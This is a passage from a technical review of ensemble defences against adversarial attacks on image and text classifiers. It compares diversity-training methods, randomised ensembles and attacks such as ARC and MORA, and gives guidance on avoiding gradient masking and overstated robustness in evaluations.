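In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), Deng and Mu prove that two networks, combined by averaging or by taking the larger score, have a lower expected error rate than one on "ambiguous pairs", which are two similar examples from different classes. A defence that smooths a network's outputs makes such pairs harder to tell apart.

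An invented pair illustrates the mechanism. Example A belongs to class 1 and example B to class 2.

| Probability given to class 1 | Example A | Example B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.70 | 0.55 | B |
| Second network | 0.45 | 0.30 | A |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.425 | none |

Each network is confident about the example it gets right and only slightly wrong about the other, so the average gets both right. Deng and Mu's proof assumes that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one of the pair correctly with a high enough score and mislabels the other with a lower score. If the second network had the same outputs as the first, averaging would repeat the first network's error on B.

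The theorem covers fully connected networks whose loss has limited curvature. Its error rate contains no maximum over perturbations, so it does not directly apply to robust accuracy under an attack on the ensemble. It also compares two networks with a single network of the same kind, leaving open whether one network of twice the size would do as well.

A general reason to be sceptical of ensembles as a defence is that a large enough single model could represent the same function. The average of N linear classifiers is a linear classifier with averaged weights, so it has no robustness that a single linear classifier couldn't have. An average of N deep networks is likewise one wider network with N separate branches. The ensemble therefore has an advantage only if training finds a better function when the network is split into branches.

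### Separately trained networks share weaknesses

Both the averaging and the voting calculations depend on how similar the members are, and networks trained on the same data turn out to be very similar. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the "non-robust features" described earlier by Ilyas and colleagues, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but that small changes to the pixels can alter. Independently trained networks tend to learn the same ones. *Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 transferability study that found that the adversarial directions of separately trained networks overlap heavily.

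Yang and colleagues' own measurements show the overlap. They attacked ensembles of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with examples built on other ordinary ensembles, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale (about 2.5/255). Ensembles of three, five and eight members scored 9.6%, 9.4% and 9.7%. If the members had failed independently, the voting formula would predict a drop from 9.6% with three members to about 5% with five. This prediction is rough because the ensembles averaged probabilities instead of voting, but the nearly constant score is what shared failures would produce.

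Adversarial training doesn't necessarily make an ensemble's members less alike. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial examples built on one defended model fool others. They mainly limited perturbations to 4/255, because a perturbation of 16/255 can damage an image enough to fool many models that share no weakness. Attacks transferred between robust models with different architectures, but only weakly between a robust and an ordinary model with the same architecture. An ensemble of adversarially trained networks may therefore gain less from mixing architectures than its designers expect.

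The effect was strongest for purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Examples built against one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average. But all the purifiers fed the same classifier, so this figure doesn't apply to an ensemble of separate classifiers.

Raw transfer rates can also make robust members look more independent than they are, since few attacks of any kind fool a robust member. Wang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the transfer success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the target member. If transferred examples fool the target 24% of the time and white-box attacks fool it 40%, the corrected rate is 0.6.

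#### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness by counting attacks. For a given input and a pool of M models, the measure is the smallest number of perturbed inputs that together fool a chosen share of the pool, divided by M. A low value means a few attacks break most of the models.

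For a three-member vote, the chosen share should be two-thirds. If the measure equals 1/3, a single perturbed input fools two members and can defeat the vote.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared a pool whose networks differed only in their random initialisation with pools whose training or architecture also varied. At a limit of 0.05, it took substantially more distinct attacks to fool the required share of the pool with mixed architectures than of the others. Part of this difference may come from the robustness of individual networks, because the measure takes its highest value whenever no set of attacks can fool the required share.

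Their second experiment separates the two effects better. They trained 20 of the varied networks on labels from one shared teacher. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the attack success rate against individual networks barely changed. Similarly, in a pool of ten small language models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the pool-wide measure fell by 15.0% and individual robustness by 5.3%. Models that learn from the same teacher can therefore look as robust as before when tested individually and still make a worse ensemble.

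### Training members to differ

If similar members limit the gain, an obvious remedy is to train the members to differ. The main methods define "different" in different ways.

ADP, or adaptive diversity promoting, works on the outputs. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, want the members to agree on the correct class but disagree about the wrong ones. They take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scale them to a vector of length one, and place the vectors side by side in a matrix $\tilde M$. Training then rewards

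$$\alpha\, H(\bar p) + \beta \log\det(\tilde M^\top \tilde M),$$

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The determinant is largest when the vectors are perpendicular. In the ideal case with three members and ten classes, each member might give "dog" a probability of 0.7 and divide the remaining 0.3 among three wrong classes that the others rule out. No wrong class then gets more than 0.033 in the average. However, nothing in this objective requires the input gradients to differ, and an attacker can still look for a direction that lowers "dog" for everyone.

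Gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises the cosine similarity between the members' gradients, which lowers ρ in the linear model. Even with perpendicular gradients, three members gain only a factor of 1.73, and gradients that are perpendicular at the original image may become aligned after the attack's first steps.

*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a related measure, based on the fraction of directions that lower every member's confidence at once. For two members, this fraction is a quarter when their gradients are perpendicular and zero only when their gradients are exactly opposite.

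TRS (transferability reduced smooth) penalises both the similarity of the members' gradients and their length. Shorter gradients increase the distance m/G for each member separately, so a single network could get part of TRS's gain. If a paper credits that gain to diversity, its table needs a row for a single network trained with only the length penalty.

DVERGE instead looks for the weaknesses of each member and trains the others to avoid them. Training takes two images, a source and a target, and changes the source slightly until one member's internal features resemble those of the target. To a person the image still looks like the source, but that member tends to give it the target's label. The other members then learn to label it correctly. Each member takes a turn in both roles. DVERGE takes about ten times as long to train as an ordinary ensemble.

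### What DVERGE's figures measure

Yang and colleagues compared these methods using ensembles of ResNet-20s, which are small image networks, and averaged the members' probabilities. They tested each ensemble on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over three runs. In the table, arrows separate the results for three, five and eight members, and all figures are percentages. A limit of 0.03 is about 8/255.

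| Training | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 → 0 → 0 | 1.1 → 1.8 → 2.8 | 0 → 0 → 0 |
| ADP | 0 → 0 → 0 | 9.3 → 11.2 → 12.7 | 0 → 0.1 → 2.5 |
| GAL | 39.8 → 33.3 → 21.7 | 9.3 → 32.2 → 38.8 | 0 → 0.5 → 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 51.0 → 55.0 → 65.0 | 37.4 → 47.7 → 56.5 | 2.2 → 5.2 → 10.7 |
| Adversarial | 73.2 → 73.8 → 74.9 | 69.1 → 69.6 → 70.9 | 48.2 → 48.5 → 48.9 |
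| DVERGE + adversarial | 75.3 → 76.6 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 73.2 → 72.3 | 44.1 → 42.2 → 40.8 |

The transfer column is demanding in one respect, because the team made 30 adversarial examples per image from separate ordinary ensembles and counted the image as correct only if the target resisted all 30. The white-box columns use 50 steps of PGD with five random starts.

These results are easy to misread when another paper reprints them. Cai and colleagues give the three-member DVERGE ensemble as "53.2%/40.0%", which their caption defines as transfer accuracy at a limit of 0.03 and white-box accuracy at 0.01. A reader who misses the different limits would conclude that DVERGE loses only 13 points when the attacker gains full access. When both attacks use a limit of 0.03, its accuracy falls from 51.0% to 2.2%. The reprinted DVERGE pairs match an appendix table in which Yang and colleagues varied a training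 setting, so they differ slightly from the three-run averages.

#### Low transfer between members is not enough

DVERGE makes adversarial examples less likely to transfer between ensemble members, as it was designed to. In its three-member ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member at a limit of 0.03 also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. Yet a white-box attack at that limit still defeats the DVERGE ensemble almost every time.

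The linear model shows how adversarial examples can fail to transfer between members even when some perturbation fools both. If two members have perpendicular gradients, a step against the first gradient leaves the second member's margin unchanged, so the example doesn't transfer. But a step against the sum of the gradients lowers both margins, and the attacker needs only 1.41 times the original distance to reach the ensemble's boundary. An example built on one member isn't built to fool the other, so its failure to transfer is weak evidence that no perturbation fools both.

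DVERGE's transfer scores also depend on the surrogate. When the attacker's surrogates were also trained with DVERGE, the three-member ensemble's score at 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8%, and the eight-member ensemble's from 65.0% to 32.0%. More than half of the accuracy on transferred examples came from having different weaknesses from an ordinary network. An attacker who knows the defence can remove that advantage without seeing the target's weights.

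#### What extra members add

Going from three to eight adversarially trained members raises white-box accuracy at a limit of 0.03 by only 0.7 points. Accuracy drops by 11 points between limits of 0.02 and 0.03, so a gain of 0.7 points corresponds to moving the boundary about 2% further away. If the members' gradients were unrelated, the averaging formula would predict 63% further. The comparison is crude, because the attack is in ℓ∞ and Yang and colleagues trained these ensembles jointly, but it suggests that the members remain very similar.

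Adding DVERGE to adversarial training in an eight-member ensemble raises clean accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0% and transfer accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.03 by about two points, but lowers white-box accuracy at the same limit by eight points. White-box accuracy also falls as members are added. Yang and colleagues explain that each new member increases the weight of the DVERGE term relative to adversarial training, so the ensemble uses more of its capacity for diverse non-robust features and less for robust ones.

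ADP's smaller gains are less trustworthy. Its eight-member ensemble scores 2.5% under the white-box attack but 0% under the weaker transfer attack. Yang and colleagues regard this reversal as a possible sign of gradient masking. Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% for three ADP members and 23.4% for three ordinary ones at 0.01, but they used only ten steps of PGD.

Yang and colleagues report no results for one network alone, so their results can show what happens when an ensemble grows from three members to eight, but not how much the first three gained over one.

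### Later methods and the gain from ordinary training

Since 2020, researchers have often dropped the idea that ensemble members should simply be as different as possible. Deng and Mu's method, iGAT, attacks the whole ensemble, distributes the resulting examples among the members, and adds a penalty aimed at the weakest one. They report improvements of up to 17% from adding it to existing ensemble defences. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes in its review of the field that margin boosting, which trains members in sequence, did not beat the earlier diversity methods.

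CEAT, the method in *Learning from Peers*, trains the members to cooperate. When it trains one of three members, it gives extra weight to images on which the other two disagree, because that member then has the deciding influence. The weight grows exponentially with the gap between the probabilities that the other two give the correct class. At the paper's most robust setting, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the weight by about 12. The paper compared CEAT with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using three ResNet-20s and a perturbation limit of 0.031.

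| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| LAFED | 86.94% | 49.24% | 46.04% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 51.44% | 47.71% |
| Same training as CEAT, without its added terms | 85.51% | 56.36% | not reported |
| CEAT | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

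All these versions include adversarial training, which is why DVERGE scores 48.72% here but 2.2% in the DVERGE-only row of Yang and colleagues' results. LAFED and FASTEN are later methods that diversify the members' internal features.

CEAT beats FASTEN, the best earlier method, by 7.8 points under PGD. In a separate ablation table, an ordinary recipe without CEAT's added terms already leads FASTEN by 4.9 points. It trains each member with its own optimiser on examples that attack the whole ensemble. Penalties that keep each member's outputs similar on clean and attacked images, and its clean outputs close to the correct label, add another 2.1 points. The cooperative part of the method, which gives extra weight to images on which the other members disagree, adds only 0.8. The ordinary recipe also beats the other five earlier methods, so some of the six may have lost more from their training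 set-up than they gained from diversity. It has no AutoAttack score, so we can't tell whether its lead would survive a stronger test.

The comparison also has no row for a single network. Adding a fourth network to the ensemble, or using three networks of different depths, raised CEAT's AutoAttack score to about 53%, only one or two percentage points higher than with the original three networks.

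Some of the benefit of diversity training may not require an ensemble at test time. Cai and colleagues replace each layer of a network with several alternative copies, so that choosing one copy per layer gives a complete network. With two copies per layer, a ResNet-20 contains 524,288 such networks. They train these networks on each other's weaknesses, much as DVERGE does, but keep only one. They report that this single network outperformed the earlier ensembles, including DVERGE with eight members. If so, part of the ensembles' gain in these tables comes from training rather than from combining predictions, and a single network can keep that part.

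## Attack the ensemble as a whole before trusting its score

When an ensemble gains much more than the few points that averaging usually adds, the attack may be less effective against several networks than against one. Five problems commonly cause this, and each produces visible signs in the results.

| Problem | Symptom in the results | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The attack uses only one member | The attacked member fails while the others stay near their clean accuracy | Attack the combined output and report every member's accuracy on the resulting images |
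| The attack runs too few steps | Accuracy is still falling at the last step | Keep doubling the steps until the score settles |
| Averaged probabilities saturate | An attack on the logits beats the attack on the probabilities | Build the images against averaged logits, then test them on the real ensemble |
| A vote gives no gradient and no graded score | PGD does little more damage than random noise | Build the images against a smooth version of the vote, then test them on the real one |
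| Random selection makes gradients noisy | Scores vary between runs, or extra restarts raise the accuracy | Average the gradients over all members, and also attack the members one by one |

### Attacks that cover only part of the system

Attacking only one member can make a weak ensemble look strong, especially if the members were trained to have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published DVERGE networks and built adversarial examples for each one. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on the examples made for the others but had 0% on those made for it. If a randomised ensemble chose one of the three with equal probability, an attack on a single member would leave it with about (0 + 87 + 87)/3 = 58% accuracy. An attack designed for the whole ensemble reduced its accuracy to 14.9% at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

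The same problem arises when someone combines several kinds of defence. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They tested three combinations:

- feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if they differ too much;
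- an ensemble of specialists, where one general classifier and many classifiers for subsets of the classes have to agree;
- three independently invented detectors of adversarial examples, where the system rejects an image if any of them objects.

For each combination, the team searched for small perturbations that would get past all the parts at once. The table shows the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations they found, so larger numbers mean a stronger defence.

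| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

The combinations make the attacker's task harder than no defence does, but they add little to their strongest component. On MNIST, an attacker needs perturbations 23% larger against feature squeezing than against colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination appears weaker than colour reduction alone, probably because the search against colour reduction missed some smaller perturbations. The three detectors together raise the required size by about 60%, but only to 0.18, well below the 0.5 that CIFAR-10 evaluations usually allow.

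He and colleagues also tested how often an example made for one detector evaded another, and found rates from 18% to 96%, depending on the pair. The joint search succeeded even where transfer was low, as white-box attacks did against DVERGE. The experiments used about 100 images per dataset and combined filters and detectors, so they provide little evidence of how much combining separately trained copies of a robust network would help.

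### Averaged probabilities and opposing gradients

An attack can include every member of the ensemble but effectively target only some of them. With two classes, if a member assigns probability p to the correct class, p changes at the rate p(1 − p) with respect to the member's logit margin.

| Logit margin | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

If an ensemble averages these two members' probabilities, the uncertain member contributes over 4,000 times as much to the gradient as the confident one, assuming their margins are equally sensitive to the image. PGD's steps therefore depend almost entirely on the uncertain member. With one uncertain and two confident members, PGD can fool the first and then nearly stall, because the fooled member's probability has saturated near zero and the other two members' probabilities are still near one. The ensemble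 still classifies the image correctly, although a perturbation within the limit may exist that fools two members.

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, identify this saturation as one reason why standard attacks overrate ensembles, and diversity training as the other. When diversity training makes the members' gradients point in different directions, their sum may be small or may point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. An attack that follows the sum can fool most members and still leave the ensemble's answer unchanged. Conversely, when an ensemble averages logits, a few badly fooled members can outweigh a correct majority. The number of fooled members is therefore a poor guide to how close the attack is to success.

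The MORA attack changes the weight of each ensemble member's gradient as it runs, according to how easy that member is to attack. The tests covered ensembles that average probabilities, average logits or vote. All the defences were less robust than earlier attacks had suggested, and most had robust accuracy at or near 0% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02 (about 5/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. MORA beat AutoAttack, among other attacks, so a good AutoAttack score is not enough to show that an ensemble is robust.

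These results are strongest for ensembles that rely on diversity instead of adversarial training, such as ADP, GAL and DVERGE in their basic forms. They don't show that testing with standard attacks overstates the robustness of ensembles of adversarially trained networks by as much. When members resist attack individually, there is less room to overstate the ensemble's robustness, because it doesn't depend on the attack failing to fool them together.

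### Votes and score-based attacks

A majority vote has no gradient, so PGD does no better against it than its random starting point. Yu and colleagues replace each vote with a smooth approximation that sharpens the member's probabilities, which gives the attack a gradient to follow. An evaluator who does this should still measure the attack's success against the actual vote.

Attacks that use no gradients can also fail against an ensemble that votes. A score-based attack makes a small change to the input and keeps it if the correct class's score falls. Suppose five members each give the correct class a probability of 0.9, and a change lowers all five to 0.7. Averaging the probabilities would show a drop of 0.2, but all five members still vote for the correct class, so the vote count stays the same and the attack discards a useful change.

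Attacks on text classifiers typically replace words with similar ones, and many decide which words to replace by measuring how far the correct class's score falls. If a voting ensemble returns only a label or a vote count, most words seem to have no effect, and the attack uses up its queries on poor choices. The benchmark may then show a large advantage for the ensemble that comes from its output format.

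A reviewer can check whether the attack received the same kind of output from every system. If the attacker is supposed to see probabilities, the ensemble should return averaged probabilities, or the evaluator should use the averaged probabilities to build the altered texts and then test those texts on the vote. If the attacker is supposed to see only labels, the single model must also return only labels, and both systems need an attack designed for label-only access.

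### Random selection

A randomised ensemble takes as much compute to run as a single network, but it is harder to attack because each gradient may come from a different member. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built one from three adversarially trained networks with different architectures. Under PGD, the networks averaged 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacked separately, while the randomised ensemble reached 64%, an apparent gain of 12 points. AutoAttack's version for random models, which averages gradients over repeated draws, combined with Square Attack, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 47%.

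With few members, the evaluator can compute every member's loss and weight it by the probability of drawing that member, instead of sampling. Dbouk and Shanbhag call PGD on this expected loss adaptive PGD. They shorten it to APGD, which is also the name of a different attack in AutoAttack. Adaptive PGD removes the sampling noise, but they show that it can still miss adversarial examples.

#### Why the expected loss can mislead

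Fooling one of two equally likely members halves a randomised ensemble's expected accuracy, but an attack that maximises the expected loss may fool neither. Suppose two linear members have perpendicular gradients of length 1, both have a margin of 0.45, and the ℓ2 limit is 0.5. Directing the whole perturbation against one member lowers its margin by 0.5 and fools it. Splitting the perturbation equally between them can raise the expected loss more, but it lowers each margin by only about 0.35 and fools neither.

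| Perturbation of size 0.5 | Margins afterwards | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two gradients | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Directly against the first member | −0.05 and 0.45 | 0.61 | 50% |

Adaptive PGD selects the first perturbation because its loss is higher, even though that perturbation fools neither member. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove more generally that, for linear classifiers, each step of adaptive PGD is equivalent to a step against a single auxiliary classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

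Their own attack, ARC, considers the members in turn and accepts a change to the perturbation only if it doesn't raise the expected accuracy. For linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, they prove that ARC finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists. For deep networks, ARC relies on a linear approximation at each step and has no such guarantee.

#### A lead that disappeared

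The main target was boosted adversarial training (BAT), which Pinot and colleagues proposed in 2020. BAT adversarially trains one network, then trains a second on adversarial examples made against the first. The second network resists those examples but has no robustness to examples made against itself. The ensemble chooses between the two networks at random, using the first about 90% of the time.

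Dbouk and Shanbhag compared such pairs with the first network alone. The results below use an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | One network, PGD | Pair, adaptive PGD | One network, ARC | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 49.01% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 42.36% | 40.71% |
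| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 18.36% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 21.03% | 19.54% |

Under PGD and its adaptive version, the pair leads the single network by 11 to 15 points with the same inference compute. ARC removes nearly all of that lead. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the pair is worse than the single network, by about five points on CIFAR-10, but that figure compares the pair under ARC with the single network under PGD. When ARC attacks both, the pair is 1.65 points behind on CIFAR-10 and still three points ahead on SVHN.

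The case against the pair is clearer in ℓ2, where it trails by 3.0 to 5.7 points on all four datasets when ARC attacks both sides. The safest reading is that BAT's large gain was an artefact of the attack, and that the pair is usually slightly worse than its first member. The small ℓ∞ gaps might change again under a better attack.

#### A bound that needs no new attack

A reader could have spotted the problem in the CIFAR-10 result without running ARC. Let member i have robust accuracy $A_i$ under its own attack, and let the ensemble draw it with probability $\alpha_i$. An attacker who ignores all the other members leaves an expected accuracy of at most

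$$\alpha_i A_i + (1-\alpha_i),$$

even if every other member answers every image correctly. For the CIFAR-10 pair this gives about 0.9 × 45.66 + 10 = 51.1%. The reported 61.10% is ten points higher, so adaptive PGD must have missed many adversarial examples that ordinary PGD on the first network would have found. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own tests agree: when the ensemble strongly favours the first network, attacking that network alone works better than any of the adaptive attacks they tried before ARC.

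Another warning sign was that the attack became weaker with random starts and restarts. Adaptive PGD left the CIFAR-10 pair with 61.10% accuracy, while a version with ten random restarts left it with 62.95%. The restarts kept the perturbation with the highest expected loss, which was not always the one that fooled the most members.

DVERGE was affected as well as BAT. At 8/255, a randomised ensemble of three DVERGE networks had 43.4% accuracy under adaptive PGD, close to the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network. Under ARC, the ensemble's accuracy was 14.9%, as reported earlier.

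#### Separately trained members as a baseline

Dbouk and Shanbhag also built randomised ensembles from up to eight ResNet-20s, each adversarially trained on ℓ2 perturbations from a different random seed. Every member had about 62% robust accuracy. Picking one of the eight at random, with equal probability, raised robust accuracy by less than three percentage points over using a single network.

Here ARC was only slightly stronger than adaptive PGD, because every member was robust and there was no weak one that PGD could fail to exploit. The gain is therefore more trustworthy than BAT's, but the defender has to train and store eight networks to get it. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommend this kind of ensemble as a baseline for every new method of training ensembles. A method that can't beat this baseline hasn't shown that its special training helps, even if it does much better than a single network.

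### Gradient masking inside a randomised ensemble

AutoAttack should catch models that merely mask their gradients, because it includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Boytsov and colleagues found that random selection can defeat this safeguard. They placed a small denoising front end before an ordinary classifier and trained only the front end against PGD, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate.

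The front end barely alters the image, so an evaluator can bypass it by building adversarial examples from the classifier's own gradients. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ResNet-18s at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | Bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0% | 1% | not applicable |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ordinary networks | 2% | 76% | not applicable |
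| Random choice of three, each with a front end | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD, and random selection stops Square Attack because the scores that attack compares come from different networks. With only one of these defences, one of the two attacks still works. With both, the ensemble keeps 70% accuracy against AutoAttack's averaged-gradient attacks and Square Attack combined, even though it has almost no robustness.

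The same happened on other datasets. The best randomised ensembles of ordinary networks with front ends scored 74% on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet under this expanded AutoAttack, but 5%, 3% and 0% when the attack bypassed the front end. A version built on networks with mild adversarial training fell from 90.8% to 18.2% on CIFAR-10. The test sets had only 500 images, or 200 for ImageNet, but sampling error could not plausibly explain such large gaps.

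The bound from the previous case also applies here. A single network of the last kind scored 15.2% when the attack bypassed its front end. If the ensemble picks one of three such networks with equal probability, its robust accuracy can't exceed about (15.2 + 200)/3 = 72%, even if the other two score 100%. The AutoAttack figure of 90.8% is therefore too high.

Boytsov and colleagues describe further signs of gradient masking. One is accuracy that falls too slowly as the perturbation limit grows. At an ℓ∞ limit of 1, on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so no classifier can be robust, yet the models with front ends kept some of their accuracy. Another sign is a gradient-free attack that beats PGD. PGD is normally the stronger attack, and on an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 it reduced accuracy to 42%, while a version that estimates gradients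 from scores reduced it to 53%. On a single network with a front end, the gradient-free version was stronger.

AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random model, but Boytsov and colleagues say it is easy to miss. The version of AutoAttack recommended in the warning uses only gradient attacks, which makes it the wrong choice for a model that masks its gradients. But AutoAttack can work well on randomised ensembles, as their results with ordinary adversarially trained members show. An evaluator therefore has to check what the ensemble contains before deciding which attacks to trust.

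### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" dispute

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that feeds a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and attaches small classifiers to many of its layers. The members of this ensemble are layers of one network, so it is closer to a model with several heads than to a set of separately trained networks.

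A rule named CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest class score from all of that layer's scores. Then it subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score of a class is its third-highest resulting value across the layers, so one or two layers can't decide the result by themselves.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. They also had evidence that seemed to rule out gradient masking. When they started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards a class such as "cat", recognisable cat features appeared. Robust networks often have gradients like this.

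#### The critique

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its public code and got 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 score is below the original claim because Fort and Lakshminarayanan used larger models and longer training for their best results.

Two existing tests suggested that the evaluation was unreliable. First, the team plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes, which make gradient attacks work poorly. Most of the spikes vanished when the team fixed the random noise. Second, they retrained the last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on the altered model. The attack found an adversarial example in only 60% of these tests. Because it missed so many that were known to exist, its results can't support a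 claim that the original model has few.

Zhang and colleagues then built adversarial images against a version that averaged the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax. They also averaged gradients over the random noise and finished the attack on the real defence. In the first version of their paper, the attack reduced accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein described a similar attack at about the same time in a public comment on the original paper.

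#### The error in the critique

In 2025, Fort published a note on implementation errors in the attack. The code had allowed perturbations larger than the stated limit of 8/255, so some images counted as successful attacks were not valid adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and published new results.

| Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 72% | 48% |
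| Released code, AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Critique, first version | 4% | 1% |
| Critique, corrected | 11% | 14% |

The main conclusion still holds, since AutoAttack had overstated robust accuracy by 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. But the first critique's claim that the defence had almost no robustness was wrong on CIFAR-100, where the defence scored 14%. That is well above the 1% expected from random guessing, though far below the 37% that Boytsov and colleagues list for the best leaderboard model trained without extra data. The corrected figures come from 100 test images, so each is uncertain by about six or seven points.

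Critiques therefore need the same scrutiny as defences. Accuracy measured under an attack is normally an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it may fall below the true value if images outside the permitted limit are counted as successful attacks. Evaluators can guard against this by saving the adversarial images, measuring the largest change in each one and checking that all pixel values are legal. Publishing the images lets others repeat the check without rerunning the attack.

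### Equal attack effort

Each gradient step against an ensemble of N networks requires a forward and a backward pass through all N. If an evaluator spends the same computing time attacking each system, and that time allows 500 steps against one network, it allows only about 100 against a five-member ensemble. This favours the ensemble, which may already need more steps than a single network, like the undefended pair that fell from 38% to 2% in the 2018 experiment.

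Giving both attacks the same number of steps is better but may not be enough. Scionis and colleagues measure effort in queries, defined as the total number of forward and backward passes through the target model, so a pass through a five-member ensemble counts as one query although it runs five networks. Equal query budgets thus give both attacks the same number of steps, but the attack on the ensemble may be further from its best result when the budget runs out.

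The way out is to run the attack on each side until it stops making progress. Scionis and colleagues' method shows why this is fair. For every image, it keeps the smallest successful perturbation found so far, and a larger budget continues the search from there. Let B(q) be the set of images for which the attack has succeeded within the limit after q queries. Successes are never lost, so for q′ > q,

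$$B(q) \subseteq B(q') \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \hat A(q') \le \hat A(q),$$

where  is the measured robust accuracy. More effort can lower the estimate or leave it alone, and it can't push the estimate below the true value. A thorough attack on the ensemble is therefore never unfair to it, even if it takes 20 times as much computing time as the attack on the single network.

This argument depends on how the evaluator scores the attack. The attack must keep the perturbation that reduces accuracy most, not the one with the highest loss. Extra restarts raised the BAT pair's score because the attack selected by loss. If the model is randomized, the evaluator must also test the final image on fresh random draws. A model that answers correctly 95% of the time has a more than 99% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 attempts. Counting one such mistake as a successful attack would make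 the model seem to have no robustness.

#### When to stop

A practical rule is to keep doubling the number of attack steps until the resulting change in accuracy is small compared with the gap between the models. Suppose an ensemble leads a single network by three points. If the last doubling lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 1.5 points and the single network's by 0.1, more steps could still erase the lead. If it lowered both by 0.1, further steps of the same attack are unlikely to change the ranking.

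Extra attack effort usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Scionis and colleagues score a set of attacks by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks they had. On one CIFAR-10 defence in the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, this score was 96.6% with 4,000 queries, 98.2% with 8,000 and 98.8% with 12,000. Their study evaluated existing defences and combined attacks rather than classifiers, so these figures don't show how many queries are needed to attack an ensemble of classifiers.

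An attack can also converge to the wrong value. Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the number of steps against the BAT pair, and adaptive PGD remained much weaker than ARC throughout. Convergence shows only that more steps no longer improve that one attack. The evaluator should therefore add a second attack that works differently, run both attacks on both systems, and count an image as broken if either attack succeeds.

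An ensemble that takes longer to attack may offer some protection in practice, because real attackers also have limited computing time. Robust accuracy doesn't measure that protection, since it covers every allowed perturbation, however long it takes to find. Authors who want to claim it can report how much computation the best known attack needs to reach a given success rate on each system. High accuracy after a short attack doesn't establish the claim, because a better attack may succeed just as quickly, as MORA often did.

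## Count the resources and match them

Even when an ensemble keeps its lead under a thorough attack, that lead may come from extra resources. A matched comparison gives both sides the same amount of a stated resource. To set one up, authors have to count the ensemble's extra resources and decide which resource their claim depends on.

### What an ensemble may have more of

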